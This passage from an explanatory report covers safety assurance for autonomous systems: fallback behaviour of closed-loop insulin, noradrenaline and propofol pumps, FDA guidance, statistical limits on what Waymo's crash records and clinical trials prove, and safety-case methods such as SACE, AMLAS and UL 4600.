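| Insulin from a pump, type 1 diabetes | Over a few hours | High glucose, then ketoacidosis | Several hours |
| Noradrenaline, patient in shock | Half the drug has gone in two to three minutes | Blood pressure collapses and organs lose their blood supply | Minutes |
| Propofol, a common sedative, patient on a ventilator | Usually minutes, longer after days of use | The patient wakes during surgery or pulls out the breathing tube | Minutes to tens of minutes |

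An insulin pump can safely be stopped for less time than many people would expect, because it normally delivers only fast-acting insulin and the wearer has no long-acting dose in reserve. Still, a half-hour pause does little harm, while an overdose can make someone unconscious in an hour or two. Pausing is therefore a sensible first step if the software detects a possible overdose.

Noradrenaline has a half-life of two and a half minutes, so only about 6% of it remains ten minutes after an infusion stops. A pump that loses its blood-pressure signal should therefore normally keep the infusion running.

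With a sedative, the right response can be opposite for two patients. Too much propofol can stop a person from breathing, so if the patient is breathing without a machine, stopping the drug is usually safer. But if the patient is in surgery and has also received a drug that paralyses the muscles, stopping propofol could leave them awake and unable to move. A designer cannot choose the fallback based on the drug alone, because the pump also needs information about what else is happening to the patient.

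### What to give instead of nothing

One alternative is to hold the last safe rate, which is the rate the pump was using before the fault. This suits a noradrenaline patient who has been stable for an hour, but not insulin, because a closed-loop pump's latest rate may be a temporary correction. If a person normally needs 1 unit an hour, but the pump is giving 4 after a large meal when its sensor fails, holding that rate for three hours would deliver 9 unneeded units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that is far more than enough to kill. Holding the average rate over several hours would be safer, but if the sensor had been misreading throughout those hours, the average would be wrong too.

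A preset basal rate avoids this problem. Basal insulin is the steady background supply that the body needs between meals, and a clinician or the wearer can program the rate in advance. But the setting gets out of date. Someone who has relied on the automatic mode for two years may have gained weight, changed jobs or started a new drug without checking the preset rate. The software could prompt the wearer to review the preset rate whenever their average dose has drifted well away from it.

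For noradrenaline and some sedatives, the pump can also reduce the dose gradually. Lowering the rate by 10% every five minutes, for example, gives the patient's circulation some chance to adjust and a nurse more time to arrive. The main benefit is the extra time, because a patient who still needs the drug will deteriorate anyway, but more slowly. Gradually reducing background insulin makes little sense, because a person with type 1 diabetes will still need it afterwards.

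The most capable option is a simpler controller with its own sensor. If the continuous blood-pressure signal from a tube in an artery fails, a basic program could take a reading from an arm cuff every few minutes and make small, capped changes to the dose. It would control the pressure less closely than the main software, but it would still detect a collapse. The other three options give the drug without any blood-pressure readings.

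### What US guidance asks for

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust a drug, gas or other treatment in response to a measurement from the patient. Its recommendations are not binding. It defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally.

FDA gives the example of a pump that loses its sensor. The pump alerts the user and switches to delivering the drug at a predetermined level. It should also show how much drug it has given, the patient's recent vital signs, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem. Before automatic dosing resumes, the pump should prompt the user to enter what they gave in the meantime.

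The guidance also asks manufacturers to:

- make sure the fallback mode does not stop a user from taking over safely
- allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls
- test that users can carry out whatever the fallback requires of them
- consider limits on the dose, on how fast it changes, and on the total given, including drug that has not yet taken effect
- record every change of mode, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure

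FDA also describes how a good controller can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding slowly, the controller can hold blood pressure steady by giving more and more noradrenaline, so the pressure alarm never sounds. When the pump reaches its maximum rate, the patient may suddenly collapse. FDA therefore recommends warning the user when a device is nearing its limits, such as when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

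These are sensible requirements for a pump at Festor level 3. Many of them are less useful at Festor level 4, because a message about a disconnected sensor is useless if nobody reads it. The predetermined dose then has to be safe until the sensor works again or somebody comes, which could take much longer than a typical reaction time. A manufacturer would have to show how long that dose stays safe, and for which patients.

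### A strategy for leaving the operating domain

The FDA is mainly concerned here with devices that have detected a fault. A system can also leave its operating domain while all its parts are working. For such cases, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to define a "minimum risk strategy", which sets out how the system should respond to keep the danger as low as possible.

Often the best response is for the system to return to its operating domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep, for instance, should rise. If a system can't return, it may fall back on a set of basic behaviours. A satellite in safe mode turns its solar panels towards the sun, points its antenna at Earth and listens for commands. Developers also have to check that a familiar response still makes sense outside the domain. A drone that loses contact with its base might normally land, but it shouldn't if the wind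 has blown it out to sea.

Suppose a car without controls runs into dense fog on a freeway, and its operating domain requires clear visibility. If it can see 40 metres ahead on a wet road, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within the distance it can see only when going slower than about 31 miles per hour. But dropping abruptly from 65 to 31 could cause a crash behind it, so it should slow steadily with its hazard lights on. If an exit is close, the car should take it, because a quiet road is a much better place to wait. Otherwise it should stop on the shoulder, as far from the traffic as possible. It should stop in lane only if it can no longer tell where the lane ends.

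An insulin pump might follow a similar strategy if its glucose sensor fails at midnight, while the wearer sleeps alone. The pump's operating domain requires a working sensor, so it should first try to reconnect and sound its alarm. If glucose was low or falling at the last reading, it should pause insulin for a limited time. Then it should deliver insulin at a preset rate that is deliberately a little too low.

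Suppose, for example, that the last reading was 120 mg/dL and the wearer needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour. At a preset rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump gives 1.2 units too many over six hours, and glucose falls to about 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. At 0.6 units an hour, the pump gives 1.2 units too few, and glucose rises to about 180 mg/dL, the top of the normal target range, which the wearer would barely notice.

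Hawkins and colleagues add that the strategy must account for the risks that affected people are willing to accept, and they note that those who bear a risk are often not the ones who decide about it. A pump wearer can at least discuss the preset rate with a doctor, but a driver behind a robotaxi on a foggy freeway has not agreed to the risk it poses.

### Being able to stop, or having time

People often argue, with good reason, that cars suit full autonomy better than drug dosing because a car can stop. A car parked in a quiet side street can stay there for hours, usually without leaving its passengers worse off. An insulin pump has no comparable setting, because the diabetes continues whatever the pump does.

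The opposing argument is that slow-acting drugs allow more time. A car in fast traffic may have a second or two to respond to a failure, while an insulin pump on a cautious preset rate can probably get its wearer through to the morning, when they can see the warning and replace the sensor. The extra hours help much less if low glucose has already left the wearer unable to act.

The first argument seems stronger if nobody will ever come, since a parked car can wait almost indefinitely and a patient cannot. But somebody nearly always comes eventually, so the system mainly needs to keep people safe until then. By that standard, an insulin pump overnight is a better candidate for running without a human backup than a robotaxi on an elevated ring road with nowhere to pull over, and a robotaxi on slow streets with plenty of kerb space is better than either.

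A pump giving noradrenaline cannot safely stop, and if it gives the wrong dose, the patient may have only minutes. Noradrenaline would therefore be one of the last drugs to give without an anaesthetist or nurse nearby, even though a computer can hold blood pressure more steadily than they can.

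## What driving records and clinical trials can show

In the noradrenaline trial by Joosten and colleagues, the controller treated 15 patients. If it killed one patient in 500, a trial of that size would still have a 97% chance of ending without a death. The worst harms are rare, so a short record without any of them is weak evidence of safety.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system does serious harm at a rate of *r* per trial, where a trial can be a mile, a patient or an hour of use. The chance of getting through *n* trials without harm is:

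(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If harm occurs at a rate of *r* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is about 5% when *rn* is 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* trials without harm.

If 300 patients use a dosing system without a severe event, the upper bound on the risk is 1% per patient. Up to 1,000 severe events among 100,000 patients would therefore be consistent with the trial. In the trial by Wilmot and colleagues, patients used the automated pump for about 31 years in total without a severe low. That excludes only rates above about 10 severe lows per 100 years of use, which is close to the rate under usual care in the iLet trial.

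Driving in the US results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses a rounder figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and gets 300 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation famous in 2016. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace at which they would reach 275 million in less than a year and a half. Proving safety by driving therefore seems more feasible now than it did in 2016.

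If the fleet has one death, the requirement rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million, and with two it rises to about 525 million. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Over 12 billion miles, human drivers would have about 144 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would have about 115. Such counts typically vary by about 12 in either direction by chance, so the gap of 29 is only just large enough to detect reliably.

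### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to estimate their rate reliably. Waymo publishes a running comparison for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
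| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At these rates, the driverless cars had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for injury crashes and about 85% to 99% for serious ones. Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the main question is whether the benchmark is fair.

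Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5.

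Waymo also has to report minor crashes that ordinary drivers often don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for airbag crashes and still finds an 82% reduction, so the result doesn't depend on the correction.

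Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the benchmark counts two crashed vehicles, because each driver has had a crash. US drivers had 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022 but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look much worse than they are.

Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it has no figures on how far people drive at each hour.

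### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, handled the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried neither expensive sensors nor a famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

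Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

For human drivers in San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because IIHS averages over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. By the IIHS figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is still 76% below the human rate.

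The IIHS method relies on researchers' judgement of companies' crash descriptions, which leave things out. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. If that share applies to Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes should have counted, the reduction falls from 68% to about 44%. This is a harsh test, since police may attend a minor robotaxi crash when they would ignore a similar crash between ordinary cars. However, police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged clearly reportable, so the method may instead have counted too many crashes.

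Categories with few crashes provide little evidence. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

### What the record says about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles, but others have tried to make one. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman points to two fatal crashes in about 127 million Waymo miles, or one per 64 million. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo looks worse on this comparison.

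However, these figures measure different things. Waymo's covers fatal crashes involving one of its cars, whoever caused them, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. The national figure covers deaths, so a crash that kills one person adds one to it even if three drivers were involved. The IIHS data allow a better comparison, because they show that human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on surface streets. That makes Waymo look slightly better than average. But with only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from one in 18 million miles to one in 520 million, so neither comparison proves much.

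Counting the crashes that involve a driverless car is also a crude measure, because the count can include crashes that another car started. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

Serious injuries are probably the best guide to deaths. If deaths make up the same share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for other cars, a 95% fall in serious crashes implies a large fall in deaths. But that share could differ if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, as Henry Liu, director of the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, suspects. In the IIHS sample, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had someone unbelted.

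The magazine The Argument published *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* as a reply to Zipper. Its headline is right about injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo has driven, but Zipper's headline is right about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths needs about 2 billion miles of driving.

### Objections to the record

Waymo's staff wrote most of the analysis, and six months before the IIHS paper, Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent study. Waymo replies that it publishes its data and that federal rules require it to report crashes. Insurance claims provide another check, because they come from people who say a car harmed them. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. All of these studies rely on Waymo's mileage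 figures, but an error in those figures could explain the whole reduction in injury crashes only if the cars had driven fewer than 50 million of the 271 million miles reported.

Many of those miles were driven with no passengers, so a crash could not have injured anyone inside the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect in federal reports of fairly serious driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Because these figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, they can't be used directly to correct Waymo's 82%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell just as much. Injury crashes with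 pedestrians fell by 93%. Empty cars therefore seem to explain part of the injury result, but far from all of it.

The limited range of roads is a more serious problem. All 271 million miles were driven on surface streets, mostly slow ones, in cities with little snow. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the cars behave on freeways. The trouble Waymo had with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is therefore consistent with the results in the table.

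Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a bad one could make old miles irrelevant. Starting over is practical for injuries because Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars have about 3. If the whole fleet used a version that was as bad as a human driver, the difference would be clear within a week or two. For deaths, the fleet would need more than a year on each version, and no version lasts that long.

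The miles also include help from remote staff. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, objects that it "is not enough to claim your car is safe" without describing that help. Waymo answers that remote assistance is part of the design. The record measures the safety of the service as people use it, including the staff. It cannot show how safe the service would be with half as many agents or with none, so a company that cut its staffing could not rely on it.

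Crash statistics also omit cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car, so it leaves out a driver who swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a tree. Police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched, so the comparison treats robotaxis and human drivers the same way. However, human drivers seldom stall at a junction while waiting for someone to answer a question, as robotaxis sometimes do.

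Zipper adds that cheap, pleasant rides could increase traffic and so increase total crashes. Waymo replies that it would have to raise overall driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. Its own figures imply a higher threshold. If a robotaxi mile brings 18% as many injury crashes as a human-driven mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each mile they replaced. But a ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk may not replace any driving.

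Critics in New York want a tougher benchmark. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues for comparing robotaxis with professional drivers, whom it puts at 14 times safer than the city's average driver. According to Gothamist, the report found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire cars. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison, since robotaxis would replace them, but the figure of 14 is doubtful. City Journal notes that the report took its two injury rates from sources with different definitions, and that yellow taxis are far safer than average for serious injuries but worse than average for injuries and for deaths. Kelly McGuinness, a coauthor of the report, says Waymo hasn't driven enough to support its claims, and that objection also applies to the report's figure of 1.5.

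None of this evidence transfers easily to another company. IIHS told Zipper that it lacked the data to draw conclusions about Zoox or Tesla. If each of Zoox's 105 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would take about 65 years to cover 250 million miles. Researchers could compare the fleet's injury crashes with the human rate after about a year, if Zoox published its mileage. Until then, the industry's strongest safety record comes from cars that still have steering wheels.

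Insurers have to set a price before such a record exists. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem for fleets entering a new operating domain. In credibility weighting, an insurer starts from experience elsewhere and gives the new record more weight as it grows.

### Three kinds of evidence about doses

One argument in Schneier, *AI vs. Human Drivers*, is that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. A drug company can, however, assign its new treatment at random, and Waymo has not done the equivalent with its cars.

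| Evidence | What researchers do | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to the system or usual care | Only chance and the treatment separate the groups | Too few patients to measure rare harm |
| Simulated patients | Run the controller on equations that stand for patients | Dangerous faults hurt nobody | Misses whatever the equations omit |
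| Past records | Estimate how a new policy would have done from doctors' decisions | Many thousands of real patients | Few may have received the doses the policy prefers |

A randomised trial has its own comparison group, with the same kinds of illness over the same months, so it needs no benchmark from police files or hospital averages. But it must be large to detect changes in rare events. Researchers need about 4,700 people in each group to show reliably that a system halves the rate of a severe event from 1% to 0.5% of patients. Most trials of insulin pumps have a few hundred people in total, which is enough to give a good measure of how long blood glucose stays in the target range but too few to measure reliably how often it falls dangerously low.

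In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin. It contained 300 virtual patients, each with their own sensitivity to insulin and speed of absorption. Developers can simulate a blocked tube or a doubled meal thousands of times at little expense. But a test in which none of the 300 has severely low blood sugar does not show that the rate in real patients is below 1%, because all 300 follow the same equations. If those equations leave out illness or a sensor that reads low, adding virtual patients won't show the effects.

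No simulator of that quality exists for sepsis. Festor and colleagues point out that software in intensive care lacks some of the information it needs for a good decision, unlike software playing the Atari games on which researchers often test reinforcement learning.

### Judging a new policy from old decisions

That leaves past records. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

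weight = chance that the new policy would give this dose ÷ chance that doctors gave it

The estimate for the new policy is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients get more weight if they received a dose that doctors rarely gave but the new policy would often give, because they represent everyone who would receive that dose under the policy.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 similar patients with sepsis survived. The new policy would give all of them a dose that doctors gave to only 10. Each of those 10 has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, and the other 990 have a weight of zero. If 9 of the 10 survived, the estimated survival rate is 90%, so the new policy seems to halve deaths. But the estimate rests on only 10 people. One more death among them would lower it to 80%, the same as the actual survival rate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

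Treatment over several days makes this much worse, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. A five-day stay involves 30 decisions for the AI Clinician. If doctors choose the policy's dose 90% of the time, about 4% of patients get the policy's dose every time. If doctors choose it half the time, about one in a billion does. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that an evaluation based on thousands of sepsis patients can depend on a handful of them.

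Those few may also be unusual. When Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, they reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the software would have chosen. Those doses may have been better, but doctors may also be more likely to match the software on straightforward patients, who tend to survive anyway. The weights can correct only for differences in severity that the records contain.

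Developers can keep the software's dosing close to what doctors already do, so that more patient records match it, but this leaves less room to improve on doctors' decisions. They can also run the software on current patients' data and log its advice without showing it to doctors. The logs show how often the software disagrees with doctors and whether it proposes absurd doses, but not what would have happened to patients if they had received the doses it advised.

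### Simulated crashes and rare scenarios

Car developers can replay a case with a different decision, which sepsis researchers cannot do convincingly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

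This is decent evidence that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes. It gives no estimate of the crashes that only software would cause, because the sample includes only crashes that people had. Reconstructions of those crashes would not have included a robotaxi pulling over with a woman underneath it.

Scenario tests make rare events common. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles. A developer simulates 10,000 versions, with different speeds, distances and light, and the car hits the child in 2. The estimated rate is:

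1/100,000 × 2/10,000 = 1 in 500 million miles

Ordinary driving would need 1.5 billion miles without such a collision to support the same claim. Simulation can replace those miles only if the child appears as often as assumed, the simulated sensors fail as real ones do, and the 10,000 versions resemble what happens on streets. An error in the assumed frequency changes the estimated collision rate by the same factor, so if children run out ten times as often, the car hits one every 50 million miles.

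Developers also have to think of the scenarios to test. Liu says about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or disengage are routine for people. A list of situations that human drivers find hard would therefore miss many that driverless cars handle badly, such as smoke across a street with no cones. Liu would like to see controlled experiments that vary conditions such as weather, which would at least check the simulated results against how physical cars perform.

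### Adding engineering evidence to failure-free hours

Aircraft makers have the same problem on a larger scale. A critical system on an airliner must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify airliners anyway because they also have evidence of how engineers designed and checked the system.

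Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that, after all the checks, engineers are 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that it has some and fails at an unknown rate *q* per hour. The system then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will also get through the next 100,000 is:

(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−110,000*q*)) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−10,000*q*))

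Nobody knows *q*, so the method assumes the value that gives the lowest chance of success. If *q* were high, the system would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the next 100,000 hours would probably pass safely, so the worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 40,000 hours. The chance of success is then still 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that without the engineering evidence, the chance of surviving even another 10,000 hours would be about 50%.

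A manufacturer can build on this year by year. Ten thousand hours of testing support 100,000 hours of use by a small first fleet, and those hours support a larger fleet the next year. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping, a term unrelated to the resampling method of the same name.

The 96% depends on the engineers being 95% sure that the system has no dangerous faults. If they are only 50% sure, it falls to about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to systems built on machine learning, because nobody understands them well enough to justify such high confidence. After a single dangerous failure, the chance that the system is fault-free is zero. Waymo's cars have had several such failures, and after each repair the company's engineers would have to justify a new figure for the new software.

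The method suits the simple safeguards around an AI better than the AI itself. Engineers can inspect every line of code that enforces a pump's hard dose limit and test it at each boundary, so they could plausibly be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults. The pump's failure-free hours then support confidence in ten times as many future hours without failure, as long as nobody changes the limit.

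## Building a safety case

A pump's hard dose limit can work perfectly for years and still allow a fatal dose if somebody set it for an adult and a child wears the pump. Test results and failure-free hours can't rule this out by themselves. A safety case has to connect them to a conclusion about safety, using claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. For an insulin pump at night, a very small one might look like this:

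| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | A fault in the dosing software cannot give the wearer a dangerous overdose during the night |
| Argument | Whatever the software requests, a separate limiter allows at most 1 unit more than the preset background supply |
| Evidence | Engineers inspected every line of the limiter's code, and it blocked all 10,000 excessive requests in testing |
| Assumption | One extra unit is not dangerous for this wearer |

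In the adult from the earlier examples, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, so an extra unit might take them from 120 to 70. In a small child, one unit can lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, so the same extra unit could kill. The limiter would have worked and every test result would still be true, but the claim would be false because it relied on a false assumption.

A full case can contain hundreds of claims. Engineers often draw them as a tree, in which a broad claim at the top splits into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. They also reuse argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, say that reusing patterns saves effort but can be dangerous if the template doesn't suit the system.

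### York's eight stages

The University of York's SACE guidance provides such patterns for autonomous systems. In version 1.1, from July 2026, Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then split it into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. Developers then work through eight stages, returning to earlier ones when they find something new.

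| Stage | What developers have to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operating context | The operating domain covers everything that affects safety, in enough detail | An office robot's domain specifies which walls are see-through, because laser sensors can miss them |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | They have found the decisions that could do harm | A pump keeps its rate while glucose rises |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for the system's behaviour would prevent that harm | A car leaves enough room to react if the car in front brakes |
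| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements on each part preserve the intent of those rules | The rule about distance becomes a requirement on the brakes |
| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements | Two detectors of different types look for obstacles |
| 6. Hazardous failures | They have found and dealt with dangers that the design itself creates | Low sun dazzles a shuttle's cameras, so it drives too close to the footpath |
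| 7. Operation outside the domain | The system stays safe if it leaves its operating domain | A car meets a flash flood |
| 8. Verification | Tests, simulation or mathematical proof show that the system meets its requirements | Tests include rare situations that could kill |

Developers repeat stages 4 to 6 at each level of detail, from the whole car down to a single camera. In stage 6 they go through a list of prompts, such as "more", "less" and "intermittent", and ask what each would mean for a given part. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible". That prompt would lead a pump's designers to consider a faulty glucose sensor that reads 90, a value most of the software's checks would accept.

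**Hazardous decisions.** A conventional hazard analysis can leave unusual situations to the operator. An autonomous system has to deal with them itself, so stage 2 examines every point at which it makes a choice. Developers compare what is true, what the system believes and what it does. For a pump that is deciding whether to change its rate, a few of the combinations are:

| Glucose is really | The pump registers it as | The pump | Result |
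| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | Rising | Keeps its rate | Glucose may reach an unsafe level |
| Rising | Falling | Stops | Glucose rises faster |
| Falling | Rising | Increases its rate | Severe low glucose |
| Falling | Falling | Stops | Safe, if it stops early enough |

The first row comes from the York guidance, and the others come from applying the method. With three trends, three beliefs and four possible actions, this decision has 36 combinations. Five more yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the wearer is exercising, would raise that to 1,152. Developers therefore have to leave out some detail, and they may leave out something that matters.

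Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario without reference to the system's belief. "Glucose rises and the pump keeps its rate" is hazardous whether the sensor was wrong or the software chose badly. This is sensible because otherwise a safety case that dealt only with sensor errors could appear complete.

**The safe operating concept.** Stage 3 turns the hazardous scenarios into rules for how the whole system must behave. The rules can include a reduced operating domain, which is a narrower set of conditions in which the system may operate after a fault. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at a speed low enough to stop within the distance its other sensors cover.

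The York example of an insulin pump in a hospital is less convincing. If the pump loses its connection to the patient's records, it may have to hold its current rate until the connection returns or a health professional acts. If that rate is a temporary correction, holding it for hours could be fatal, so the example works only if somebody comes soon.

The safe operating concept also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as given. Developers could therefore complete all eight stages correctly with a threshold that most people would reject.

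**Outside the operating domain.** Evidence from inside the operating domain doesn't show what happens outside it, so stage 7 supports a separate claim. If a car spent one hour in a thousand outside its domain and was 500 times as dangerous there, a third of all the harm would happen in that hour. The developers have to show that the system recognises when it is leaving, stays safe while outside, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions. They also have to describe the conditions it might meet outside, though Hawkins and colleagues concede that this description can include only what the developers can imagine.

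SACE has two other limits. Its top claim covers the system's whole life, but its activities cover only the work before deployment. It also deals with one system at a time. A car that stops at a dark traffic light and waits for advice could look safe when analysed on its own, but 800 cars doing so at once would block a city's streets.

### Arguing for the machine-learning parts

SACE leaves machine-learning components to its companion guidance, AMLAS. Developers normally write a specification of what software should do and check the code against it. A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from examples, so nobody has written a full specification. AMLAS therefore treats the data as part of the specification and requires a separate argument for each of six steps: the component's role, its requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the installation in the finished system.

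Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop-sign detector. The car needs the detector to find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. They then translate these needs into a standard score for object detectors, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden.

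The translation is the riskiest step. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames a second, a car records about 180 frames of a stop sign over the last 80 metres. A detector that misses 9 scattered frames of every sign is harmless. Another detector might see 95 of every 100 signs in every frame but never see the other 5, which are behind branches. Both detectors find signs in 95% of frames, but a car using the second drives through five stop signs in every hundred. The average score can be the same in both cases, so the safety case also needs results for each sign.

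Developers must show that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough. Completeness is difficult even for a stop sign detector, because the levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage in the AMLAS example can combine in 1,728 ways. Developers may have to alter ordinary pictures to get the rare combinations. A different team should choose the final test data and look for cases likely to defeat the detector.

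The last step catches changes introduced when developers install the model in the car. The car's small computer may need a compressed version of the model, which can be less accurate, so developers have to repeat the tests on that computer.

AMLAS mainly covers systems that learn from labelled examples before release, and it doesn't cover large language models. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to choose precise safety scores and how to show that the data are good enough, so developers using the method must answer those questions themselves, in writing.

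### What UL 4600 and Waymo add

The standards organisation UL wrote UL 4600 for products that work without human intervention. The standard sets out the topics that a safety case must address, and its first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), includes long lists of prompts for road vehicles. A careful team would use both SACE, which provides a method for finding hazards, and UL 4600, which lists things that other engineers have already thought of. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for SAE levels 3 to 5, and combines UL 4600 with the newer ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

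UL 4600 sets goals and lets the developer decide how to meet them. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives the example of avoiding pedestrians, which a car might do by steering around those it detects, or by stopping if it can't steer around them. A complete case would also need an argument covering pedestrians the car fails to detect, such as the woman under the Cruise car.

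Later editions added requirements about people who have to deal with a driverless car. The second edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), requires that occupants be able to get out safely whenever they want. The passengers stuck on Wuhan's elevated ring road could open the doors, but some had nowhere safe to go. The third edition (2023) covers the period after a crash, including vehicles left in dangerous positions and parts that might switch on while emergency crews are working.

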